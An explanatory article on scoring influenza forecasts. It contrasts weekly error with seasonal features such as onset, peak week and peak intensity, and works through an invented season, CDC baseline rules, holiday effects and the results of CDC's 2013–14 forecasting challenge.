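# Scoring epidemic forecasts on peak timing, peak intensity and outbreak onset

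## Why weekly error is not enough

Epidemic forecasting uses existing data to predict how many people will fall ill over the coming weeks and how the rest of a season will go. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has coordinated influenza forecasts since the 2013–14 season. It skipped only 2020–21, when there was too little influenza to produce stable forecasts, according to CDC's *About Flu Forecasting*. Outside research groups make the forecasts, and someone then has to determine which ones were good.

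The obvious way to score a forecast is by its weekly error, the average difference between the forecast and observed values across weeks. An evaluator can instead score seasonal features, which describe the season as a whole: the week it starts (onset week), the week with the highest activity (peak week), the level of activity that week (peak intensity) and how long activity stays high. A forecast can do well on weekly error and badly on every seasonal feature.

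### The data and the forecasts

All of these scores rely on weekly surveillance data. The simplest measure is the case count, the number of new cases in a week, for instance from positive laboratory tests. For outpatient visits, about 4,000 health care providers tell CDC each week how many patients they saw and how many had influenza-like illness (ILI), meaning a fever of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough or sore throat. CDC weights the state figures by population to get a national ILI percentage. Other respiratory viruses can cause the same symptoms and so raise this percentage, as CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance* acknowledges. Hospital admissions measure influenza more specifically because they include only patients who tested positive for it at admission or in the 14 days before. US acute care hospitals must report these admissions weekly. Emergency departments also send in data.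 CDC's early challenges asked for forecasts of the ILI percentage, and its current ones centre on hospital admissions.

CDC's numbered weeks run from Sunday to Saturday, and week 1 is the first with at least four days in the new calendar year, according to the New Mexico Department of Health's *MMWR Week Description and Corresponding Calendar Dates (2006-2025)*. (MMWR is CDC's *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*.) Most years have 52 weeks and a few have 53. In CDC's *MMWR Week Log (2025-2026)*, week 1 of 2026 starts on 4 January, so the week before it is week 53 of 2025.

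Forecasters issue a new forecast every week as data arrive. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts* describes US influenza challenges in which forecasters made 33 weekly submissions per season, from week 43 of one year to week 18 of the next. Each submission contained forecasts of three seasonal features (CDC calls them "seasonal targets") and of the ILI percentage one to four weeks ahead. Weeks ahead were counted from the latest published data, which ran about two weeks behind, so the one-week-ahead forecast was for the week before forecasters made it.

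A forecast can be a single number, called a point forecast, a set of probabilities, or a range. *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health* (Lutz, Huynh and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a forecast with probability 0.1 that the season peaks in week 1, 0.7 for week 2 and 0.2 for week 3. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) gives a range of 4,100 to 24,000 new admissions for the week ending 28 February. The wide range shows how unsure the forecasters were, which a point forecast would not show.

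Probability forecasts need a score that does not reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. Suppose an evaluator awarded points equal to the probability that a forecast gave to the week that turned out to be the peak. A forecaster who believes the 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 above can expect 0.54 points for reporting them honestly (0.1² + 0.7² + 0.2²), but 0.7 points for claiming to be certain of week 2. Under a proper scoring rule, no report has a better expected score than the honest one, judged by the forecaster's own beliefs. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) treats the score as a penalty and writes this condition as S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, where S(P, Q) is the expected penalty for reporting P when the outcome follows Q. The rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P and Q are the same.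 *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses the opposite sign, so that higher scores are better. The logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened, is strictly proper. It is also better when higher, and the honest report above has an expected score of −0.80, while an overconfident report of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05 has −0.97.

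### A season that the flat forecast wins

Here is an invented season of 12 weeks, with two point forecasts for all of it.

| Week | Observed cases | Late forecast | Error of late forecast | Flat forecast | Error of flat forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 105 | 85 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 105 | 75 |
| 3 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 105 | 55 |
| 4 | 100 | 30 | 70 | 105 | 5 |
| 5 | 220 | 50 | 170 | 105 | 115 |
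| 6 | 400 | 100 | 300 | 105 | 295 |
| 7 | 600 | 220 | 380 | 105 | 495 |
| 8 | 420 | 400 | 20 | 105 | 315 |
| 9 | 230 | 600 | 370 | 105 | 125 |
| 10 | 110 | 420 | 310 | 105 | 5 |
| 11 | 50 | 230 | 180 | 105 | 55 |
| 12 | 30 | 110 | 80 | 105 | 75 |
| Mean | 188 | 185 | 160 | 105 | 142 |

The late forecast has the right shape and height but runs two weeks behind. Its total for the season is 2,215 cases, against 2,260 observed. The flat forecast predicts no epidemic and misses nearly half the cases, yet its mean absolute error, the average size of the weekly miss, is lower, at 142 against 160 for the late forecast.

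The flat forecast's value, 105, is the median of the observed weekly values, so it is the best possible constant under absolute error, and nobody could have known it beforehand. But any constant from 30 to 220 would have beaten the late forecast, though only slightly at the two ends of that range. The flat forecast also scores better when errors are squared to give large misses more weight, with a root mean square error of 201 against 212 for the late forecast.

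The late forecast has the larger total error because its mistiming is counted twice. In weeks 1 to 8 it is too low by a total of 985 cases, because the real wave has begun and the predicted one has not. In weeks 9 to 12 it is too high by 940, because the predicted wave arrives after the real one is over. Most of the flat forecast's error, 1,350 cases, comes from missing the wave, and the other 350 come from being too high in the quiet weeks.

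Meteorologists use the term "double penalty" for what happens when a forecast predicts an event but slightly misplaces it. Haiden and Lledó (2023), in *Verifying high-resolution forecasts*, give the example of heavy rain forecast slightly away from where it falls. The forecast is penalized once for missing the rain where it fell and again for predicting rain where there was none, so its error is twice that of a forecast with no rain. *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* (2021) describes the same problem with timing in household electricity use, where a forecast that predicts the right peak half an hour early can score worse than a flat forecast.

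The full factor of two applies only when the forecast feature and the observed one do not overlap. The two waves in the table do overlap, so the late forecast still beats a forecast of zero cases all season, which would have an error of 188. If it had been one week late instead of two, its error would have been about 96, well below that of the flat forecast. Weekly error therefore tolerates small timing mistakes, and how small they must be depends on how sharp the peak is. *Quantifying double-penalty effects and mitigating their impact on forecast verification* points out that point-by-point scores do not register how far a feature is misplaced. For an epidemic wave, this becomes true once the forecast and observed curves no longer overlap.

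Overstating the size of an outbreak can also give a forecast a worse weekly error than a flat line. Srivastava, Singh and Lee (2022), in *Shape-based Evaluation of Epidemic Forecasts*, compare a model that always foresees a surge but overstates its size with one that just repeats the latest value, and note that mean absolute error may favour the second. In the invented season, a forecast with every week's timing right but every value doubled would have an error of 188 cases a week, compared with 105 for the flat line. Correlation, which several early influenza studies used, is too lenient on errors in size. It would give the doubled forecast a perfect 1, and *A systematic review of studies on forecasting the dynamics of influenza outbreaks* warns that correlation coefficients do not measure how close the predicted values are to the observed ones.

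Real forecasts do go wrong around peaks. In *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*, forecasts made two to four weeks before a peak were too low more often than too high, while those made within a week of the peak tended to be too high.

### Why good forecasters flatten their curves

Weekly error also pushes even a well-informed forecaster towards a flatter curve. Suppose she knows that the invented epidemic is coming, with its peak of 600 cases, but thinks weeks 5, 7 and 9 are equally likely for the peak. To minimise her expected absolute error in any one week, she should enter the median of the values she thinks possible for that week. For week 7 those are 230 if the peak comes early, 600 if it comes in the middle and 220 if it comes late, so she enters 230. The same method gives 400 for both week 6 and week 8. Each entry is the best one for its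 own week, but together they form a curve with two humps and a maximum of 400, even though she knows the season will have one hump and reach 600.

Weekly probabilities are not enough to tell what a forecaster expects of the peak. Suppose she gives 600 cases a one-in-three chance in each of weeks 5, 7 and 9. She may be certain that the peak will be 600 but unsure which of those weeks it will fall in. She may instead believe there is a one-in-three chance of 600 cases in all three weeks and a two-in-three chance that no week reaches 600. Even a proper score, which rewards honest probabilities, cannot distinguish these beliefs if it is applied to each week separately. Evaluators therefore have to ask for a forecast of the peak itself. Teams that simulate whole seasons can provide one without much trouble. *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework*, which describes an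 entry to CDC's challenge, explains how to draw many possible season curves, read the onset, peak week, peak height and duration from each, and tally the results.

### What the features are for

Tabataba, Chakraborty and colleagues (2017), in *A framework for evaluating epidemic forecasts*, object that a general measure of the distance between two curves ignores what matters to an epidemiologist. CDC has been fairly specific about what matters, and its *Forecast Targets*, written for the teams in the 2015–16 challenge, gives a reason for each target.

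When the influenza season starts, people can still get vaccinated before the virus becomes widespread, and clinicians have reason to put influenza high on the list of possible diagnoses for respiratory illness. CDC stresses considering influenza in hospitalised and high-risk patients, for whom early antiviral treatment can be critical. If the season starts three weeks later than forecast, the forecast has lost much of its use for vaccination and diagnosis, whatever its average error over the winter.

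According to CDC, forecasts of the peak week can also help with promoting vaccination before most of the illness arrives, and with allocating staff and resources. Forecasts of peak intensity help with the same planning, because hospitals, clinics and pharmacies need to know how large a surge of patients to expect around the peak as well as roughly when it will come. In 2013–14, but not afterwards, CDC also asked for forecasts of how long the busy period would last. Tabataba and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use these to estimate how many weeks an epidemic will strain their resources.

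CDC hopes forecasts will be used in these ways, which show what an accurate forecast would be good for, but they are not evidence that any hospital changed a rota because of one. Lutz and colleagues, several of whom worked in state and local health departments, say that forecasts may fail to address the outcomes that public health responders care about. Still, the list shows why the flat forecast's lower weekly error does not make it more useful. When scored on features, the late forecast has the peak intensity exactly right and the peak week wrong by two. The flat forecast is 495 cases short on peak intensity and has no peak week to score, since all its weeks tie.

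The timing error and the height error also need separate scores, because the late forecast would have been more useful to some people than to others. It would have worked well for a pharmacy ordering a season's supply of antivirals. A hospital that used it to bring in extra nurses for week 9 would have planned for 220 cases in week 7 and faced 600. No single average of the two errors would serve both the pharmacy and the hospital.

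### The case for weekly scores

Weekly error still matters because many decisions concern only the next few weeks, and for those officials need the weekly values. CDC said it requested forecasts one to four weeks ahead because they let health officials prepare for near-term changes and bridge the gap between reported data and long-range seasonal forecasts. CDC has since given weekly values higher priority. In the 2025–26 season, its *FluSight forecast hub*, the site through which teams submit forecasts, made weekly hospital admissions the primary target and placed peak week and peak intensity last among the four other targets.

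Weekly values also supply far more evidence. Take one location in one season of the older challenges. The 33 submissions contain 132 week-ahead forecasts, which an evaluator can check against 36 different weekly values. They also contain 33 forecasts of the peak week, and all 33 face the same single outcome. A team with a lucky hunch about that one week can look brilliant from October to May. Forecasts for the nation and its ten health regions raise the count to 11 peaks a season, but an early national season usually means early regional ones, so these are not 11 separate tests. (Neighbouring weeks resemble each other as well, and 36 weekly values are worth fewer than 36 independent ones.)

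Feature scores also miss some errors. A forecast of 600 cases in week 7 and 20 in every other week of the invented season would match its peak week and peak intensity exactly but leave out nearly two-thirds of its cases. A hospital that relied on this forecast would have prepared for 20 cases in week 6, when there were 400.

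## Reading the features from weekly data

An evaluator scoring a forecast on a seasonal feature has to read that feature from the observed and predicted curves by the same rule. The rules below for the peak, take-off, duration and speed come from Tabataba and colleagues, and the onset rule is from CDC's instructions to its teams for 2015–16. In the table, x(t) is the number of cases in week t. The last three columns apply the rules to the invented season and its two forecasts.

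| Feature | Rule | Observed | Late forecast | Flat forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peak intensity | largest x(t) | 600 | 600 | 105 |
| Peak week | the t with the largest x(t) | 7 | 9 | all weeks tie |
| Onset week | first t for which x(t), x(t+1) and x(t+2) are all at least the baseline, here 150 | 5 | 7 | none |
| Take-off week | first t for which (x(t+2) − x(t)) / 2 is above 150 | 5 | 7 | none |
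| Intensity duration, threshold 300 | number of weeks with x(t) above 300 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Intensity duration, threshold 200 | number of weeks with x(t) above 200 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Speed of epidemic, from week 1 | (x(peak) − x(start)) / (peak week − start week) | 97 | 73 | undefined |
| Speed of epidemic, from onset | same formula | 190 | 190 | undefined |

Peak intensity and peak week need no threshold, but they depend on a single week, so one bad report can change both. The evaluator also has to decide which weeks belong to the season. Kandula, Yamana and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of mechanistic and statistical methods in forecasting influenza-like illness*, allowed peaks from week 40 to week 20 of the next year. Numbering weeks from the start of the season is safest, because calendar week numbers start again in January and some years have a week 53. The chart of outpatient visits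 in CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) shows a week 53 even for years that had none, and CDC fills it with the average of weeks 52 and 1. A season's length measured from that chart may therefore be one week too long.

The onset rule dates the season to the first of the three weeks, but nobody can apply it until the third week's figure is in. In the invented season, the onset in week 5 can be confirmed only with the data for week 7, which is the peak. Tabataba and colleagues use a looser rule, under which the season starts in the week influenza's share of patient visits exceeds a threshold, even if it doesn't stay there. A single odd week in October could then start the season.

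Sources also differ on whether a week exactly at the baseline counts. In the 2013–14 challenge, the ILI percentage had to be above the baseline (Biggerstaff, Alper and colleagues, 2016, *Results from the centers for disease control and prevention's predict the 2013–2014*). By 2015–16, a percentage equal to the baseline also counted. CDC usually rounds these percentages to one decimal place, so exact matches are not rare.

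The take-off week of the invented season depends on the same question. Its slopes, each measured over two weeks, are 15, 35, 85, 150 and 190 for weeks 1 to 5. Tabataba and colleagues require the slope to exceed 150, so take-off is week 5 and the "take-off value", which they score separately, is 190. If a programmer writes "at least 150" instead, take-off is week 4. The late forecast is two weeks behind under either rule, as long as the evaluator uses the same rule for both curves. If the evaluator uses one rule for the observed season and the other for the forecast, the error becomes one week or three.

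The right slope threshold in cases also depends on the size of the population. If every count in the invented season were ten times larger, the slope would be 350 in week 2, and take-off would move from week 5 to week 2 even though the curve's shape would be the same. Tabataba and colleagues used 150 for their influenza data, but they leave epidemiologists to choose a threshold for each disease and area.

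Intensity duration also changes with its threshold. Three observed weeks were above 300 cases, and five were above 200. The late forecast gets both durations right, because duration does not depend on when those weeks occur. With a threshold of 100, the flat forecast would have a duration of 12 weeks, against 6 observed. An evaluator therefore needs a basis for the threshold, such as the number of patients a hospital can treat without extra staff.

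The speed of an epidemic is the slope of a straight line from the start of the season to the peak. Tabataba and colleagues describe the start both as the start of the season and as the first point in the data, which can be different weeks. If the line starts at week 1, the observed speed is 580 cases over 6 weeks, or 97 a week, and the late forecast is too slow at 73. If it starts at onset, both speeds are 190, so the late forecast has no error in speed. The formula also divides by zero when the start and the peak are the same week.

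When a forecast consists of many simulated seasons, forecasters can either read the peak from the average curve or average the peaks of the individual curves. Kandula and colleagues took their point forecasts from the average of all the simulated curves, which flattens a peak of uncertain timing much as weekly medians do. If the invented season's peak could fall in week 5, 7 or 9, the average curve never rises above 350, while the three peak heights average 600.

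### How CDC sets the baseline

CDC's baseline is the average ILI percentage in the "non-influenza weeks" of the three most recent seasons, plus two standard deviations:

baseline = m + 2s

Here m is the mean of those weekly percentages and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. If the mean were 2.1% and the standard deviation 0.5 percentage points, the baseline would be 3.1%. If quiet weeks followed a bell curve, about one in 44 would exceed the baseline by chance. The three-week rule makes it less likely that such weeks will be counted as an onset, though it would work better if neighbouring weeks were independent.

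CDC uses laboratory results to identify the quiet weeks. A non-influenza period is at least two consecutive weeks, each with less than 2% of the season's positive influenza specimens from public health laboratories. Tabataba and colleagues describe the 2% as a share of the season's ILI cases instead, which can give different quiet weeks. When another virus causes many ILI visits but influenza is scarce, the week is quiet under CDC's definition, and that week's high ILI percentage raises the baseline.

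For 2025–26, the national baseline was 3.1%. Regional baselines ranged from 2.0% in Region 7 (Iowa, Kansas, Missouri and Nebraska) to 4.5% in Region 2 (New York, New Jersey, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands), and CDC warns against applying the national figure to a region. Baselines also change over time. The national baseline was 2.0% in 2013–14 and 2.1% in 2015–16. Part of the rise since then may be because CDC stopped excluding patients whose symptoms had a known cause other than influenza in October 2021.

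An old season can therefore look different against a new baseline. Region 2 peaked at 4.1% in 2015–16, according to *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* (McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2019). Its baseline then was 2.3%, and its season began in week 4. Against the 2025–26 baseline of 4.5%, the same season would have had no onset. Evaluators who compare several seasons should use each season's own baseline, but CDC has published regional baselines only since 2007–08.

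Small changes to a baseline matter less when cases rise steeply. In the invented season, any baseline above 100 and up to 220 gives an onset in week 5, and any baseline above 220 and up to 400 gives an onset in week 6. Above 400 there is no onset, despite the obvious epidemic, because at most two weeks reach the baseline.

### Thresholds outside the United States

CDC's method needs the total number of patient visits, which many countries do not report. Kramer, Pei and Shaman (2020), in *Forecasting influenza in Europe using a metapopulation model*, had this problem with data from 12 European countries. They multiplied each country's weekly count of respiratory illness by the share of influenza tests that were positive that week, to remove illness with other causes. They then multiplied the result by a scaling factor and treated the product as cases per 100,000 people. They defined onset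 as the first of three consecutive weeks with more than 500 of these scaled cases.

Kramer and colleagues looked for a scaling factor that would put a country's seasons in the range where their forecasting model had worked best in earlier research, with between 15% and 50% of the simulated population catching influenza in a season. To avoid tuning the factor to the season they were forecasting, they calculated it from the country's other seasons, so one country can have different factors in different years. If a week has 40 cases before scaling, a factor of 12 gives 480 scaled cases, which is too few for onset, while a factor of 13 gives 520, which is enough. The choice of factor can therefore change the onset week and always changes the peak intensity, but it doesn't change the peak week, because it multiplies every week of the season equally.

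Much of Europe uses the moving epidemic method, which the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control and the World Health Organization's European office endorse (Ontas, 2026, *Establishing influenza epidemic thresholds and intensity levels in Türkiye*). *Establishing seasonal and alert influenza thresholds in Morocco* lists the method's three steps. Analysts first split each past season into the weeks before, during and after the epidemic. They then calculate the threshold that marks the start of an epidemic, and finally set thresholds for medium, high and very high intensity.

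In outline, the first step is to find the shortest run of weeks that contains most of a season's cases. In the invented season, the best six-week run has 88% of them, the best seven-week run 92% and the best eight-week run 94%. If the analyst stops when another week would add less than 3 percentage points, the epidemic lasts seven weeks, from week 4 to week 10. The analyst then calculates the epidemic threshold from the highest values in the weeks before past epidemics began.

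This method finds the quiet weeks from the shape of the curve, while CDC uses laboratory tests. It also usually draws on more seasons. *An intercountry comparison of the impact of the paediatric live attenuated influenza* bases its thresholds on ten past seasons for England, Scotland, Northern Ireland and Ireland, and six for Wales, leaving out the 2009–10 pandemic season. A longer record makes a threshold steadier, but it also keeps data in use from before a change in how doctors record illness. CDC's three-season baseline adapts faster, but one unusual season can distort it more. Onset weeks from the two methods are not interchangeable, so an evaluator should not score a forecast of one against the other.

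### Holidays, counts and percentages

The ILI percentage can rise without any more people falling ill, because it also depends on how many patients come in for other reasons. Many people put off routine appointments around Thanksgiving and Christmas. CDC's *PERCENTAGE OF VISITS FOR INFLUENZA-LIKE-ILLNESS REPORTED BY ILINet 2025-2026 Season* shows the effect in Thanksgiving week of 2025 (week 48):

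| | Week 47 | Week 48 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ILI visits | 66,031 | 70,236 | +6% |
| All visits | 2,660,958 | 2,300,153 | −14% |
| ILI percentage, unweighted | 2.5% | 3.1% | +0.6 points |
| ILI percentage, weighted by state population | 2.5% | 3.0% | +0.5 points |

If total visits had stayed the same, the unweighted percentage would have reached only 2.6%, so most of the rise came from the drop in visits.

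That week also shows how easily an onset date can change. The baseline was 3.1%, and every later week up to the first week of January was above it. CDC's rule uses the weighted percentage, which puts onset in week 49. An evaluator who used the unweighted column by mistake would get week 48, but only if they rounded that week's 3.05% to 3.1% and counted weeks "at or above" the baseline.

Earlier onsets have fallen in Thanksgiving week too. The 2013–14 national season began that week, when total visits dropped from 869,362 to 661,282. *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework* attributes much of the error in its first onset forecast, which was off by 1.58 weeks, to the jump in the percentage. In 2015–16, Regions 3 and 6 had their onset in Thanksgiving week, eight weeks before the nation as a whole. The holiday may well have brought these onsets forward, but it cannot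 have produced them alone, because the percentage had to stay up for two more weeks.

Holidays can also move the peak. In 2013–14 the ILI percentage peaked in week 52, at 4.6%, but the number of ILI visits peaked a week later. A forecaster who correctly predicted the week with the most ILI visits would have been off by a week on CDC's target.

Switching to counts does not remove every holiday effect. *Influenza‐like illness‐related emergency department visits* reports that in Edmonton, Canada, daily visits peaked between 26 December and 2 January in every non-pandemic season from 2004 to 2014. The median was 42.5 visits a day over the holidays and 24 in the rest of the influenza season. More illness could explain such a peak, but so could patients going to emergency departments because doctors' offices are closed. *Comparing Observed with Predicted Weekly Influenza-Like Illness Rates* (Gao,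 Wong and colleagues, 2015) lists changes in social contact, reporting and when people seek care as things that could affect ILI rates over the winter break.

Counts rise when more clinics or hospitals report, a problem that percentages largely avoid. CDC's current peak targets count hospital admissions with confirmed influenza, so a drop in routine appointments cannot inflate them. An evaluator should still check that the number of reporting hospitals stayed steady through the season.

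### Ties, second waves and seasons with no onset

Two weeks can share the highest value, and rounding makes this more likely, as Kandula and colleagues point out. In 2015–16, the ILI percentage in Region 8 (Colorado, Utah and four neighbouring states) peaked at 2.2% in both week 8 and week 11, and CDC counted both as correct. That year's score also gave credit for the weeks on either side of a peak, so forecasts received credit for any probability they placed on weeks 7 to 12, six weeks instead of the usual three.

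CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026* has a different rule for admissions. If two weeks tie for the highest count in a location, CDC does not score peak week forecasts there. This avoids making the target easier in some places than in others. CDC expects few ties, if any, and they are most likely in small states with few admissions a week. Peak intensity needs no special rule, because tied weeks have the same value.

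The standard functions for finding a maximum in R and Python return the first of any tied values without warning, so they would place the peak of the flat forecast in week 1 and give it an error of six weeks. The evaluator has to test for ties explicitly and decide beforehand how to handle them.

A season can also have two waves. In 2025–26 influenza A peaked in late December and influenza B in March, according to the National Adult and Influenza Immunization Summit (2026). The peak week describes only the higher wave, so a team that also forecast the other gets no credit for it on that measure. When two waves are nearly the same height, a small difference between them can move the observed peak by months.

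Evaluators usually date onset from the first run of at least three weeks, as *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* (Brooks, Farrow and colleagues, 2018) does. Duration is harder to define, because a season can have more than one run. Suppose the invented season had a second wave, with 200 cases a week in weeks 15 to 18. With a baseline of 150, the first wave lasts five weeks and the second four. The season's duration is then 5 weeks if only the first run counts, 9 if the evaluator adds the runs together, and 14 if it is measured from the first week above the baseline to the last. CDC defined duration for 2013–14 as the number of weeks that the percentage "remained above" the baseline, which did not specify how to count separate runs, though that season had only one, of 14 weeks. *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes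 Framework* adds up all runs of three weeks or more, which ignores brief spikes. Two waves can also form a single run, as in 2025–26, when the national ILI percentage stayed above the baseline for 15 consecutive weeks.

Some seasons never meet the onset rule. CDC's 2015–16 challenge let teams assign a probability to "no onset" as well as to each week of the season. Teams scored badly if they were sure of an epidemic that never came or ruled out one that did. The peak is harder to define in a season without an epidemic, because there is still a highest week, which may be little more than noise. Brooks and colleagues, who took part that year, record the peak week as "none" when there was no onset, whereas McGowan and colleagues mention such an option only for onset.

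Kramer and colleagues left these seasons out. Of their 198 combinations of country, season and type of influenza, 29 (15%) had no onset, and they removed these because the timing of an outbreak that did not happen is undefined. They also removed forecasts in which "no onset" was more likely than any single onset week, arguing that such forecasts tend to be too vague to help officials. These exclusions suit a study of timing, but they hide both kinds of mistake. A model that predicted an outbreak everywhere would not be penalized for its 29 false alarms, and a forecast that missed a real outbreak would be removed. Kramer and colleagues separately assessed how well their model predicted whether an onset would occur.

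## Scoring a single predicted value

An evaluator can score a point forecast of a feature by the size of its error or by whether that error is within a set tolerance. The late forecast in the invented season predicts the peak week with an error of two weeks, so it counts as a hit if the tolerance is two weeks but not if it is one.

### Size of the error

One forecast of one peak gives only one error, so evaluators average over forecast dates, regions or seasons. If x is a forecast, y the observed value and n the number of forecasts, the usual averages are:

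- mean absolute error = (1/n) Σ |x − y|
- root mean square error (RMSE) = √((1/n) Σ (x − y)²)
- mean absolute percentage error = (1/n) Σ |x − y| / y

Mean absolute error and root mean squared error (RMSE) can rank teams differently. If one team misses the peak by three weeks in each of four seasons, and another predicts it exactly in three seasons but misses by ten weeks in the fourth, the second team has the lower mean absolute error (2.5 weeks against 3) but the higher RMSE (5 weeks against 3). RMSE suits an evaluator who thinks a single ten-week miss does more harm than a few small ones.

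None of these averages shows whether a model tends to be early or late. Averaging the errors with their signs does, but early and late errors cancel, so a model that is often ten weeks off can still have an average error near zero.

Percentage error makes sense for peak intensity because a value of zero means no cases. A forecast of 540 cases against an observed 600 is 10% too low, and so is a forecast of 5,400 against 6,000 in a population ten times larger. An evaluator can therefore average percentage errors across regions without the largest region dominating the result.

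Percentages also help when peaks differ in size from year to year. *Forecasting Seasonal Peaks of Pediatric Respiratory Infections Using an Alert-Based Model* (Henríquez, Báez and colleagues, 2026) gives a model's errors for four hospitals in Santiago, Chile, in days and in numbers of children. At one hospital, the error in peak daily admissions fell by a factor of 13, from 14.5 children in 2023 to 1.1 in 2024. But the peak itself also fell, from about 20 to 7, so the error as a percentage of the peak fell by a factor of about 4.5, from 72% to 16%.

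Timing errors should be reported in weeks or days, not as percentages, because week 0 is an arbitrary starting point. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, note that percentage error is relevant only for data with a meaningful zero. The late forecast's two-week error is 29% of week 7. If the same week were numbered 50, as in the calendar year, the error would be 4%, and for a peak in calendar week 2 it would be 100%.

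### The best number to submit

The choice of score also affects which number a forecaster should submit. Take a forecaster who thinks the peak is equally likely to be 300, 500 or 1,000 cases. Her expected errors are:

| Number submitted | Absolute error | Root of the expected squared error | Percentage error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 300 | 420 | 37% |
| 500 | 233 | 311 | 39% |
| 600 | 267 | 294 | 53% |

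As with weekly values, the median (500) is the best choice under absolute error. If errors are squared, the forecaster should submit the mean, 600. Under percentage error she should submit 300, the lowest value she thinks possible, because the same miss counts for more when the peak is low. Missing by 200 cases is a 67% error if the peak is 300 but only a 20% error if it is 1,000.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, derives these rules in general and shows that scores can mislead when forecasters aren't told which one applies. He simulated 100,000 predictions of a volatile asset price by three forecasters. One knew how the prices arose and always gave the true mean, one always answered 5, and one always answered 0.05. The forecaster who always answered 0.05 had the lowest mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97 for the one who gave the true mean, and a much lower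 percentage error. Gneiting concludes that organisers must either announce the score beforehand or ask for a specific quantity, such as the median, and then use a score that suits it.

Under percentage error, a forecaster who doesn't yet know the peak scores better by forecasting low, as the table shows. Tabataba and colleagues reject the claim that percentage error favours low forecasts, because forecasts of zero and of double the observed value both have an error of 100%. That is true once the peak is known, but it doesn't account for the forecaster's uncertainty beforehand.

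### Hits within a tolerance

Scoring with a tolerance counts each forecast as a hit or a miss, and the share of hits is easy to explain to a health department. But it discards the size of each error, so with a tolerance of one week, a forecast that is two weeks off scores the same as one that is ten weeks off.

The best answer changes again under this rule. Suppose a forecaster gives week 5 a 30% chance of being the peak, weeks 6 and 7 a 5% chance each, and weeks 8, 9 and 10 a 20% chance each. Week 5 is the most likely week and week 8 is the median, but with a one-week tolerance her best choice is week 9. That forecast is a hit if the peak falls in any of weeks 8 to 10, which has a 60% chance. Naming week 8 would have a 45% chance of a hit, and naming week 5 would have a 35% chance.

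The width of the tolerance affects the score, and a fixed width is more lenient when the peak is low. One percentage point either way is 22% of the national peak of 4.6% in 2013–14, but 45% of the 2.2% peak in Region 8 in 2015–16. For the Region 8 peak, any forecast from 1.2% to 3.2% would count as correct.

### The first CDC challenge

CDC used tolerances to report the results of its first challenge, in 2013–14. Sixteen individuals or teams registered, but only nine submitted every required forecast, and two of those nine entered more than one set, which made 13 sets of forecasts. They forecast the onset week, peak week, peak intensity and duration of the national season every two weeks or so, nine times in all. Biggerstaff and colleagues counted a forecast as accurate if it was within one week or one percentage point of the observed value. For a season that began in week 48 and peaked in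 week 52, this is how many of the 13 were accurate on each date:

| Forecast due | Latest data | Onset week | Peak week | Peak intensity | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 December | week 46 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 19 December | week 49 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 January | week 51 | 12 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 16 January | week 1 | 12 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 30 January | week 3 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| 13 February | week 5 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 6 |
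| 27 February | week 7 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 5 |
| 13 March | week 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 9 |
| 27 March | week 11 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 10 |

On 2 December, only one of the 13 forecasts (8%) had the peak week right. That is no better than picking a week at random between week 40 and week 20, which would have had about a 9% chance of a hit. The median forecast was week 5, five weeks late.

The forecasts improved most after the peak in week 52. That week ended on 28 December, but the data available on 2 January stopped at week 51, and just two forecasts were right. Two weeks later the teams could see the figure for week 52, but only six forecasts had it as the peak, because a later week could still have been higher. By 30 January, with two more weeks of data, 11 were right. Across all nine dates, 56% of forecasts hit the peak week, compared with 13% across the first three. The 56% mostly reflects how many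 forecasts the teams made after the peak.

Forecasts of duration improved last, since nobody could know the length of the season until it ended in week 9. Hits for onset fell from 12 to 10 between January and late March, even though the onset was by then months in the past, so an evaluator can't assume that a forecast of something already observed will be right. Perhaps some teams were reading the onset from a fitted curve instead of looking it up in the data.

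The tolerance also affected the results for peak intensity. The median forecast on 2 December was 3.45%, 0.15 points too low to count as accurate. In the table, three of the 13 forecasts are accurate. If CDC had allowed an error of 1.2 points instead of 1, at least seven would have been, provided none of those was more than 1.2 points too high.

CDC had three judges choose the winner instead of using the hit counts. Two were from CDC but outside its Influenza Division, and one was from a university that had not entered. They gave up to 25 points for methodology, 65 for the accuracy, timeliness and reliability of the forecasts, and 10 for geographic scope. Teams that also forecast the ten regions could earn up to 50 bonus points. Of the 65 points for the forecasts, the Federal Register (2013) notice of the challenge assigned 25 to the intensity of the season, including its duration, 20 to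 timeliness and reliability, and the remaining 20 to the onset and peak weeks together.

For timeliness, the notice told judges to consider how many weeks before the onset and the peak a team had made its most accurate forecast. This rewards luck, because a team that changes its forecast every two weeks has more chances to be right early. The judges also had to consider whether a team's forecasts varied widely, which would count against a team that kept guessing, but also against one that sensibly revised its forecast when new data came in. Jeffrey Shaman's team at Columbia University won the $75,000 prize.

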